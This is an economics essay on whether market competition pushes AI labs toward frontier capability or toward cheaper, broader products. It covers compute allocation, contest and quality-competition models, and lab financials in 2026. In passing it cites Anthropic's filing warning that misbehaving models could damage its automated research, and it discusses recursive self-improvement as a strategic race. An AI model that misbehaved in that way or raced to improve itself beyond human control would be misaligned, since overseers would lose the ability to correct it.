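# Does market competition push AI labs toward broader products or toward more capable frontier models?

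## What AI labs choose between, and how economists analyse the choice

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab can compete by trying to build a more capable model than any rival has, or by making its existing models cheaper, faster, easier to use and useful to more kinds of customer. Both take money, staff and computing power, and no lab has enough to do everything it would like. So it has to choose, and what its rivals do affects how much each option is worth.

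The choice is clearest in how a lab uses its chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips (the median estimate, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million). OpenAI can use those chips to develop its next model, which will earn nothing until it is finished. It can run its current model for paying customers, which earns money at once (running a trained model to answer requests is called inference). Or it can work on making the current model cheaper to run, for instance by training a smaller model to copy the larger one's answers. Chip time spent on one of these jobs is unavailable for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between inference and research and development. The year before, research and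 development had taken the larger share.

Google faces the same problem, with more uses competing for its computing power. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in 2026 that the company was short of computing power in the near term. It was dividing what it had among frontier training, its own products such as Search and YouTube, and outside cloud customers, MarketBeat reported. Pichai said cloud revenue "would have been higher" had Google been able to meet demand. Google therefore gave up some cloud revenue by using chips for training and its own products.

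Chips are not fully interchangeable. Google's newest generation, for example, comes in one version for training and another for inference, so a lab makes part of the decision when it orders hardware. A lab's stock of chips is also fixed only in the short run, because it can rent more. OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so there is plenty left for it to rent. How easily it can do so varies. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus late in the year. A lab that rents chips still has to choose between training and serving customers, because the same money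 could rent chips for either.

### Frontier capability, product-side improvement and product breadth

Frontier capability means how well the most capable models, released or not, perform across hard tasks in general. The definition includes unreleased models because labs hold stronger models than the ones they sell. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of the company's internal measure of how well its models predict text, on which a lower score is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, read the scores off the chart as about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and about 0.73 for an unreleased model. The difference is a gain in frontier capability even though no customer can buy the stronger model. Google's work on Gemini 4 is another example of work on frontier capability. In mid-2026 Pichai described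 its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text and other data, as the company's most ambitious run yet.

Product-side improvement makes a model cheaper, faster, more reliable, easier to use or integrate, or able to take in more material at once (a longer context length), without raising its general capability. On the *Q4 2025 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call*, management said Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025 through optimised models and better use of its machines. OpenAI's first custom inference chip, Jalapeño, is another example, because it runs models more efficiently without making them more capable. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, reported that it produced more output per kilowatt, with shorter delays, than the commercial systems in the same public test, though Friar is OpenAI's finance chief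 and has a product to promote.

Product breadth is the range of uses and customers that a lab's products serve. For example, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that ChatGPT users can turn a meal idea into an Instacart grocery order and pay for it without leaving the chat. It also reports that users can give ChatGPT Work files and get back spreadsheets and presentations.

Some cases are hard to classify. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that its model Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The cost of a task depends on the price of each unit of output and on how many units the model produces before it succeeds. A more capable model makes fewer false starts, so an improvement in capability can look like a price cut to customers. Friar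 gives a similar example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high on an index of coding ability while producing 54% less output than another leading model. It was both better and cheaper to use, partly for the same reason. ChatGPT Work is also harder to classify than it looks, because nobody would want the feature if the underlying model could not complete a long task.

A workable test is whether the gain would remain if general capability were held fixed. Most of Google's 78% probably would, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic's 40% would.

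### Rate, direction and who keeps the gains

Economists separate the rate of innovation, meaning how much research firms do, from its direction, meaning which problems they work on. If OpenAI doubles its research budget, the rate goes up. If it moves half its researchers from new training methods to cheaper inference, the direction changes but the rate does not. People easily confuse the two when a company is growing fast. Research and development took a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 than in 2024, but that does not necessarily mean OpenAI did less research. Its total computing power more than quadrupled over the year, according to Epoch AI's figures, so half of the total at the end of 2025 was more than twice everything OpenAI had a year earlier.

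A second distinction is between vertical and horizontal differences in quality. A difference is vertical if all customers would prefer the same product at equal prices. For example, if two models differ only in how often they make things up, everybody prefers the more accurate one. A difference is horizontal if some customers prefer it and others do not. By late 2026 the vertical gap between the two leading American start-ups looked small. Parekh noted that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same list price and both scored about 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Customers could still have good reasons to choose one over the other. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, quoted an early tester who would not recommend GPT-6.2 over Opus 5.5 for coding but thought its ability to operate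 a computer remarkable, so a programmer and an office manager might choose different models.

Appropriability is how far a firm can keep the gains from its own innovation instead of losing them to imitators. If a lab spends a year on a training method that makes models far better at mathematics, and rivals can work out the method and match the result in three months, appropriability is low, because those rivals will also earn from a discovery that one lab paid for. Appropriability is probably higher for something like Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed together with its own models and serving software. A rival would need its own chip programme to get the same benefit.

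### A simple contest

A small piece of mathematics makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about. Suppose N equal labs compete for a frontier prize, V. The prize is what a lab expects to gain by having the most capable model, over and above what it earns without the lead. Each lab decides how many units of its resources to put into frontier work. Call one lab's effort xᵢ and the total across all labs X. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the total, so a lab that does a third of all the frontier work wins one time in three. Each unit of effort also has a cost, because the lab could have spent it on product-side improvement and earned m, the product return. The lab's expected gain from competing is therefore

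V · xᵢ / X − m · xᵢ

Economists call this standard formula a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied how much firms and lobbies spend to win favours from governments.

How much effort should a lab choose? One more unit increases its share of the total, but it also increases the total, so the benefit shrinks as the lab's own share grows. With the rivals' effort held fixed, calculus gives the extra expected prize from one more unit as V(X − xᵢ)/X². The lab should keep adding effort until that extra prize has fallen to what the unit would have earned in product work:

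V(X − xᵢ) / X² = m

Equal labs in the same position choose the same effort, x. Then X is Nx, and the rivals' effort, X − xᵢ, is (N − 1)x. Substituting both gives V(N − 1)/(N²x) = m, and therefore

x = (V/m)(N − 1)/N²

If V = 100 and m = 1, two labs spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Neither gains by changing its spending alone. If one lab raised its spending to 26, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 51%. That increase is worth 0.98, but the extra unit would cost 1. If it cut its spending to 24, it would save 1 but lose 1.02 in expected winnings. With four labs, each spends 18.75 and the total is 75.

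| Labs (N) | Frontier prize (V) | Product return (m) | Effort per lab | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 150 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.5 | 18.75 | 75 |

The first two rows show why a plain "yes" or "no" about competition can mislead. Adding labs lowers each lab's frontier effort but raises the industry's total. If each lab has 50 units of resources to divide, two labs put half of their resources into the frontier, and four put in 37.5%. The mix shifts towards products, but total frontier work rises by half, from 50 units to 75. Someone worried about how quickly the most capable models improve will care about the total, while someone who wants to know what a typical lab does with its chips will care about the mix.

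Adding rivals would usually change V and m too. If the rivals start a price war, improving a product earns less, so m falls. With four labs, halving m doubles effort per lab to 37.5, because the alternative to frontier work has become less attractive. If the rivals also copy one another quickly, a lead is worth less, and halving V as well brings effort back to 18.75. For a given number of labs, effort depends only on the ratio of V to m, so competition that reduces both in the same proportion doesn't change it. Evidence that AI prices are falling or that leads are short therefore settles little on its own, because the effect on effort depends on whether V or m falls faster.

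The contest is also wasteful for the labs themselves. Each of the two labs has an even chance of winning 100 and gives up 25 to compete, for an expected net gain of 25. With four labs, the expected net gain is 6.25. If all the labs cut their effort by the same proportion, each would have the same chance of winning and more left over, but no lab will cut its effort alone.

Neither V nor m appears in any company's accounts, but Google's lost cloud sales are a rough stand-in for the cost that m represents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI systems develop better ones, combined with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A lab that believed this would put V very high. However, this is a commentator's summary of a document written for investors, and such documents list even unlikely risks.

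All of this is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a great deal:

- Uncertainty. The labs in the contest know what the prize is worth and what a unit of product work would earn. Real labs are guessing at both, and an expensive training run can disappoint.
- Time. There is one contest and one prize. Real labs meet again at every release, and a lead in one round may help in the next or may vanish before it has paid for itself.
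- Spillovers between the two kinds of work. The formula treats a unit of frontier effort as lost to products. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes something closer to a circle, in which research produces stronger models, stronger models make better products, and the products bring in revenue. Peter Hoeschele, who runs the company's data-centre team, has gone further and said that its models are more or less always in training, as Muppidi, in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*, reported. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," Hoeschele said.

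The formula's most serious omission is spillovers. If frontier work also improves products, a unit of it costs the lab less than m, so labs will do more of it than the formula gives. The formula also wrongly assumes that labs are equal.

### The market in December 2026

OpenAI has the largest consumer business. On 2 December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, Forlini reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year, and companies calculate it in different ways. Advertising brings in about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Huxiu. Business customers are increasingly important to the company.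 The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed that quarter's growth of nearly 50% to demand for newer models and enterprise products.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, sells mainly to businesses and took in about $17 billion in the third quarter. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each paid at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of its revenue in that period, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that research took most of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%. That figure comes from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic,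 and it leaves out much of Google's business.

Google rarely has to sell a model by itself. It puts AI into Search, YouTube and its office software, and its cloud division rents models and chips to customers. The division's revenue grew 82% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Meta and SpaceXAI also train frontier models and have the chips they need, but they have far fewer customers for them. SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

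Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are cheaper than these companies' models. Chinese labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish some of the strongest, which trail the best closed models by months. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, at the start of December, and OpenAI and Google give away smaller models. Any company with suitable chips can offer a downloaded model to customers, so the model's price tends to stay close to the cost of running it. This limits what a closed lab can charge for a model that is only slightly better.

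People draw three conclusions about where competition pushes AI labs. The first is that it rewards frontier capability, because the lab with the best model wins the most valuable customers and may use its lead to build the next one. The second is that it rewards cheaper and more useful products, because rivals catch up before a lead in capability has earned back its cost. The third is that each lab's direction depends on its strengths, because distribution, customer data, chips and sales staff (which economists call complementary assets) make the same lead in capability worth more to one lab than to another.

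## The case that competition rewards frontier capability

The argument assumes that capability is a vertical difference, meaning that every customer prefers the better of two models at equal prices. A lab with the weaker model then has to cut its price or lose the sale, and the surest way to avoid this is to have the better model.

### Matching a rival's quality pays worst

Avner Shaked and John Sutton modelled this kind of competition in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982). Firms choose a level of quality and then set prices. Two firms that choose the same quality end up selling at cost, because either could take the whole market by charging slightly less. If their qualities differ, both can make a profit, because customers who care a lot about quality pay extra for the better product and the rest buy the cheaper one.

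A simplified textbook version gives numbers. Suppose customers differ in how much they value quality. Call this t, which runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, so that a customer will pay up to t dollars for each unit of quality. The better product has quality H, the worse one has quality L, and serving a customer costs nothing. The customer who is indifferent between the two products is the one for whom t equals the difference in price divided by the difference in quality. Everyone with a higher t buys the better product. If each firm then sets its best price given the other's, the prices are

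Better product: 2H(H − L) / (4H − L)

Worse product: L(H − L) / (4H − L)

Both formulas contain the gap, H − L, so both prices fall to zero as the gap closes. The table holds firm A's quality at 100 and varies firm B's.

| Quality of A | Quality of B | A's profit per potential customer | B's profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | $16.33 | $2.04 |
| 100 | 90 | $4.16 | $0.94 |
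| 100 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| 100 | 110 | $0.95 | $4.19 |

Suppose B starts at 90. Catching up with A would eliminate B's profit, while overtaking A would more than quadruple it, so B has a strong reason to aim past the current leader. But B would also earn more at 50 than at 90, because a clearly inferior product doesn't provoke a price war. Shaked and Sutton's result therefore implies that competition pushes a lab towards the frontier only if the lab has a realistic chance of overtaking the leader. Otherwise, the lab does better selling something cheap and plainly different.

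In *Natural Oligopolies* (1983), Shaked and Sutton showed that a market can hold only a few such firms, however large it grows, if better quality costs a lot to develop but little extra to supply. Competition among the best products pushes their prices so low that even customers who care little about quality prefer them to a poor product sold at cost. AI only partly fits this condition. Training is a one-off cost, but a model that reasons for longer also costs more per use, which leaves room for cheaper, less capable models.

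### Bigger markets, bigger research budgets

Sutton took the argument further in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a firm cannot get back, such as the cost of a failed training run. Technology determines some sunk costs. A salt producer, for example, needs a plant of a certain size. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, and they spend more when doing so wins customers.

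If a market yields 100 in profit before quality spending, and each firm must spend 20 on quality to compete, the market has room for five firms. If the market grew to 400 and the necessary spending stayed at 20, there would be room for twenty. But in the larger market, a firm that outspends its rivals can win far more business than before, so the existing firms raise their spending, perhaps to 80 each. A newcomer then has to spend 80 as well, so there is still room for only five firms, and the extra money goes into quality instead of supporting more competitors.

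Sutton tested the idea on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In industries such as salt, where advertising did little, larger markets tended to be less concentrated. Where advertising mattered, a few firms could dominate even very large markets.

Applied to AI, the theory implies that each new wave of customers increases the frontier prize. In the contest formula of the previous section, doubling that prize doubles each lab's effort. However, Sutton's evidence in that book was mostly about advertising, and his theory predicts only that firms will spend on whatever wins customers. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026. That spending is also an endogenous sunk cost, but it doesn't make the models more capable.

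Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), describes when competing firms do not keep raising their research budgets. Makers of flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases, do a lot of research, yet many of them coexist. Different types of meter suit different jobs, so a firm that outspends its rivals on one type does not win customers who need another. The AI market would be similar if coding, medical advice and customer service each needed a separate research programme. But one training run for a general-purpose model can improve all three, which is partly why such models are attractive to labs. The more widely the gains from training apply, the stronger the case that competition rewards frontier capability.

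Two objections apply to everything so far. The first is that rivals may imitate the leader quickly. If a rival reaches the leader's level within a few months, the market moves to the third row of the table and the leader's profit disappears. The leader then has only those months to earn back the cost of its lead, and whether it can is an empirical question. Garfinkle thinks the market could become commoditised over time, which here means that H − L shrinks towards zero.

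The second objection is that many customers may already have all the capability they can use. Somebody who wants a summary of an email will not pay extra for a model that can also prove theorems, whereas the textbook model assumes that a customer with a high t will always pay more for more quality. According to Frontier Voices, a website that collects the views of people in AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that by late 2025 open models running on local machines could handle nearly 89% of common queries. The figure is second-hand, and it measures queries rather than spending, so the remaining 11% could include most of the work that businesses pay for. Even so, it suggests that the market for the very best model is narrower than the market for AI.

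Anthropic's experience in the third quarter of 2026 bears on both objections. Its revenue grew by about 45%, after more than doubling the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when its models did worse in practice relative to rivals', with users disliking several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If that is right, customers noticed who was ahead and moved their spending within months. They could do this because many of them pay by usage. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) points out that such customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. They can leave just as quickly for a cheaper model, and Kedrosky's own concern was that they expose the company to falling prices. One quarter is also thin evidence, and Mowshowitz mentions claims of a seasonal dip and problems with data retention on another model.

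### Why research crowds into the most valuable problems

A separate argument, about researchers rather than customers, would apply even if a lab could keep the full value of everything it discovered.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who choose among unsolved problems of different value. Because the number is fixed, competition can change which problems they work on but not how much research takes place. In the model, competition leads too many researchers to work on the problems with the highest return.

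Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. To put numbers on it, suppose solving the better problem is worth 150 and solving the other is worth 100. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it. If they take one problem each, the expected total is 75 + 50 = 125. If both take the better problem, it is 75% of 150, or 112.5. A company that employed both would therefore assign them to different problems.

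Two rival researchers will both choose the better problem, because each expects 56.25 from sharing it and only 50 from working on the other one alone. The second researcher to arrive adds 37.5 to the expected value of the work but expects to receive 56.25. The extra 18.75 comes from the first researcher, whose expected reward falls from 75 to 56.25.

In general, let p be one researcher's chance of success and q the chance with two. Write z₁ for the value of the better problem and z₂ for the value of the other. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that it is efficient for both researchers to work on the better problem when

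(q − p)z₁ ≥ pz₂

Competition puts both of them there whenever

½qz₁ ≥ pz₂

With the chances above, crowding is efficient only if the better problem is worth at least twice as much as the other, but competition produces crowding once the better problem is worth a third more. Between those two values, competition alone shifts research toward the better problem.

Crowding also causes losses over time. Nobody owns an unsolved problem, so a lab that waits to work on a good one will probably find that somebody else has solved it. Competing labs therefore tackle good problems too soon, whereas a company that owned every open problem could leave some for later. When one researcher succeeds, the others working on the same problem must also bear the cost of moving to a new one. By the paper's rough calculations, these losses over time can be orders of magnitude larger than the loss from simple duplication.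 Patents don't prevent them, because patents protect solutions and the losses arise before a problem is solved.

Economists call the result rent dissipation. Researchers keep moving to the better problems until each gets no higher return there than on the least valuable problem anyone is working on. The extra value of the better problems is lost because researchers duplicate each other's work and rush.

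The frontier looks like a problem of this kind. No lab has an exclusive right to build a model that can do a month of skilled work unaided. Several labs are trying at once, with a limited supply of chips and of people who know how to train such models, and they often reach similar results at about the same time. Tech Brew (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.6, an update to its leading model, and OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour later. The close timing is weak evidence of duplicated research, because one company could have held back a finished model to spoil the other's launch, but it does show two labs spending heavily at the same time to reach similar customers.

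This argument is weakened by the model's failure to specify which problems are hot. Hopenhayn and Squintani say in a footnote that the crowded area need not be the one with the grandest discoveries, because those often have a low chance of success. It may be an area where small improvements come easily. If cutting the cost of inference by a tenth is a safe way to earn money, labs will crowd into that, and the theory fits that outcome just as well as a rush toward frontier capability. They also cite Lee (2020), who found that a valuable but difficult problem can attract too few researchers.

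Imitation can also stop rivals from crowding into the better problem. In the numerical example, both work on it only if it is worth at least 133 to them. If copiers took more than a ninth of its value of 150 and left the other problem alone, the rivals would go back to working separately. Hopenhayn and Squintani exclude this case by assuming that innovators get the same share of the value on every problem. To apply their result to AI labs, one has to show separately that the frontier pays best after imitators have taken their share.

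### When a lead helps to produce the next one

Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems, would give labs a reason to compete on frontier capability. In most industries, a better product helps a firm sell. A better AI model might also help its owner develop the next one, so the reward for leading at the frontier would include every later advance that the lead made possible.

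A lab's lead in capability can grow while its lead in time stays the same, if each generation of models speeds up work on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab takes 12 months to get from its first generation of models to its second. The new models then do much of the research, so the third generation takes six months, the fourth takes three, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind, but the leader makes more and more progress in those three months. The rival is one generation behind when the leader reaches its second, after 12 months, and three behind when the leader reaches its sixth, after just over 23 months.

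The lead is still the same number of months, but the gap in what the two models can do has grown from less than one generation to three. This weakens the objection about quick imitation, because a delay that protects a small advantage today could protect a very large one later. It also weakens the objection about satisfied customers, since a lab could profit from using a more capable model for research even if no customer wanted to buy it. If the lead also brought in money for more chips, the delay might lengthen.

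Development times may not keep halving. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a large training run takes time even if it is well designed. Progress may also get harder as the easier discoveries run out. A leader that sells its best model to the public also gives rivals a tool for catching up. To get the full benefit, it would have to keep that model for itself and forgo the revenue, at least for a while.

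The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing is the most direct evidence that a lab takes this possibility seriously. Mowshowitz found in it a plan to automate AI development to avoid losing to rivals. This is called "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors.

The passages that reporters took from the filing are more guarded than Mowshowitz's paraphrase. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's statement that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research. The company is describing the present, in a warning that misbehaving models could damage this work. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company expects its success to depend in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence.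 *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (Huxiu, 2026) says the filing includes recursive self-improvement among the safety risks. These accounts support the view that Anthropic is automating its research and thinks it must stay at the frontier. The stronger claim, that it expects to lose unless it closes the loop, is Mowshowitz's paraphrase.

According to Fortune (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI had stressed in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had more or less coded itself, as Tech Brew put it. These are big changes in how labs work, but eight times as much code does not mean that models improve eight times as fast.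 A lab's lead compounds only if the extra code produces earlier discoveries.

Readers also have reason to distrust the prospectus, because Anthropic wrote it to sell shares. Gruber (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering makes sense only to somebody who believes the company is about to win a race to superintelligence. If Gruber is right, Anthropic had a strong motive to encourage that belief. The risk warnings are biased in a different way. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a danger, so almost every prospectus warns about losing to competitors.

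Neither bias means that the company is insincere. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic also spent about $9.7 billion on computing power for model research in the first half of 2026, which is harder to dismiss than its statements. But ordinary competition for customers could explain that spending just as well as a plan to automate research could.

### Racing because the others are racing

The leaders of the labs describe a situation much like the one in the contest formula, in which all of them might prefer to go more slowly but none will do it alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that each company could in theory slow its own models at any time. The proposals to slow down depended on the companies acting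 together because competition to build more powerful models had produced part of the progress.

Anthropic said it would pause if other developers close to the frontier did the same "in a verifiable manner". The State of Brand called this pledge "excellent copy for a prospectus" because the systems for checking do not exist yet. Mowshowitz found much the same position in the filing. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators by itself, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI development has to apply to the whole industry. The pledge implies that Anthropic expects to lose something important if it stops while others continue.

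In a Financial Times commentary, *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) attributes the "race-like dynamic" towards more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders include former OpenAI staff. The hostility is personal. In a message to employees in early 2026, Amodei called OpenAI's account of its deal with the Pentagon "mendacious", and Altman had described an Anthropic advertising campaign as "clearly dishonest", Fortune (2026) reported. But if a feud is driving the race, the race is weaker evidence about the effects of markets, because different founders facing the same customers might have chosen differently. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, sees competitiveness as a more general trait among technology executives, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, does not want to join a cartel.

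Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, is more suspicious, arguing that the American companies would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that talk of dangerous superintelligence gives them a respectable way to ask for both. This is a good reason to discount what the leaders say about danger, but it gives little reason to doubt that competition is expensive for them, since Doctorow's explanation depends on that. The explanation doesn't settle which part of the competition hurts. The leaders asked for a truce on capability and not on prices, but this is only weak evidence that they feel the most pressure at the frontier, because an agreement on prices would be plainly illegal and they could hardly have asked for one.

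This case depends most on the premise that a lead in capability helps to produce the next lead. If that premise is false, labs have to recover the cost of frontier models through sales before rivals catch up, and the theories of Shaked, Sutton, Hopenhayn and Squintani are all compatible with a market in which labs do better by cutting costs. The leaders would then be describing a race that they believe in, perhaps wrongly. If the premise is true, even a short lead could be worth more than anything a lab might earn from better products in the meantime. There is good evidence that AI now does much of the labs' coding, but the claim that this makes leads grow is still mostly an inference from that evidence.

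## The case that competition rewards cheaper and more useful products

A lab that spends billions on a better model has to earn the money back before its rivals catch up. If it usually can't, the return on frontier work is small, and the same chips and staff are worth more in product work. There are three independent arguments for expecting this. The first is about prices, the second is about how a close rival affects the value of extra capability, and the third is about how firms behave when many of them are pursuing related discoveries.

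### Selling a commodity

If customers cannot tell two labs' models apart, the labs will end up selling at cost, as in the previous section's model of quality and price. Suppose each lab spends $2 to produce a million tokens (the word fragments labs use to measure output) and both start by charging $10. They will undercut each other until the price reaches $2, which covers the cost of serving customers but leaves nothing to pay for training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to eliminate profit.

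In *Up the Stack* (2026), the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur think that AI labs fit the conditions for the paradox unusually well. At least three labs have models that perform alike, and their costs are similar because methods spread quickly. A customer can buy from any of them, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly. The labs are unlikely to keep prices high by tacit agreement, since cheaper models just behind the frontier would undercut them. Switching is easy because software tools can route the same request to any provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which, unless switching is difficult, providers cut prices until they earn nothing from their clients.

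Selling more does not make up for thin margins. Narayanan and Kapur start from estimates that investors will put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, which is more than airlines usually make, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of current world output.

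The argument so far is about profits. To see how it bears on the direction of innovation, suppose one of the two labs cuts its cost from $2 to $1.50 per million tokens. It can now charge just under $2, take every customer and keep almost 50 cents per million tokens. A more capable model would also win customers, but either advantage would last only until the rival matched it. So the commodity argument favours product-side improvement only if savings are harder to copy than gains in capability, or much cheaper to achieve.

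*The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) proposes trading AI output in standard grades, with spot prices and forward contracts like those for electricity. The reward for cutting costs would be especially direct in such a market, because a lab that produced a given grade with less computation would keep the saving as profit. However, the proposal assumes that models continue to differ in their strengths and weaknesses, because otherwise there would be little point in grading them.

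Developers still differ in what their models do best. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' relative strengths across fields such as mathematics and coding, setting aside their overall ability. It found that these patterns had stayed distinct even as the top of the rankings became more crowded and usage spread across more developers. Such differences reduce the pressure to cut prices, and a lab can have them without being ahead in general capability. Business customers seem to value the choice. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's report, found that they were using several providers at once, probably because they feared getting stuck with one.

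Anthropic's margins are harder to reconcile with the commodity argument. The newsletter writer clariceqiu, in *The Year the Commodity Layer Ate the Stack*, reports estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% at the end of 2025 to more than 70% by mid-2026. Gross margin excludes the cost of training, but under the paradox, even this margin should fall towards zero. Prices also vary widely. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that open-model releases trigger price cuts by closed labs, yet one vendor's most expensive model can cost 200 times as much as its cheapest.

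Narayanan and Kapur answer that computing power is scarce for now, so a lab with no spare chips cannot take its rival's customers, however little it charges. If they are right, margins should fall as capacity catches up with demand. The surplus of chips that appeared late in 2026 makes it possible to test this. If margins stayed high through a long surplus, that would be strong evidence against their explanation.

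Narayanan and Kapur also concede that expensive training runs currently keep producing better models, which forces labs onto an "upgrade treadmill" where they put their revenue back into training. They expect the commodity market to arrive only when the treadmill slows down. They are therefore forecasting where the industry will settle, and they accept that the pressure today is towards the frontier. They regard a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement as highly implausible, but leave their reasons to a longer paper. Anyone who expects automated research to keep the treadmill running has little reason to plan for a commodity market.

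### What rivals can't copy

If model output earns little, labs will look for profit in what they build around it. Narayanan and Kapur call this moving up the stack. ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, are one step above the model itself. Labs move further up when they sell business software built around AI, send engineers to redesign a customer's work, or offer "digital workers" that join a team and learn how it operates.

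Customers find these products harder to leave. A law firm's assistant may have two years of case notes, an index of the firm's documents and instructions that the partners have refined by trial and error. Even if a rival's model is just as good, the firm would have to rebuild all of that to switch. Its staff would also have to learn a new tool. People can become attached to a model's manner as well, and OpenAI had to bring back GPT-4o after users protested. Other attempts at lock-in have been less successful, such as OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT, which might have tied developers and users to one another.

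Even a technical saving can help a lab keep customers. A lab can store its processed version of text that a customer sends repeatedly, instead of processing it again each time. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that where switching is already hard, this caching may be worth more for keeping customers' work than for letting the lab cut its price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models low prices as another way to keep customers. A lab charges little at first so that a company building on its model gains experience with it, then earns the money back later, when changing models would mean learning again. This strategy is harder to sustain if the experience carries over to a rival's model.

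A theory from the economist David Teece explains why the profit might end up there. In 1986 he argued that whether an inventor profits depends on whether it can keep rivals from using the knowledge (appropriability) and on who owns the complementary assets needed to sell the invention. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied this to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They thought patents did little to protect the models, since Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most of them, in 2017. They thought secrecy and craft knowledge protected the models more, because a lab can keep the trained parameters to itself and training a large model involves a lot of judgement that nobody has written down. But they doubted that this would keep capable newcomers out for long, because staff change jobs and secrets leak.

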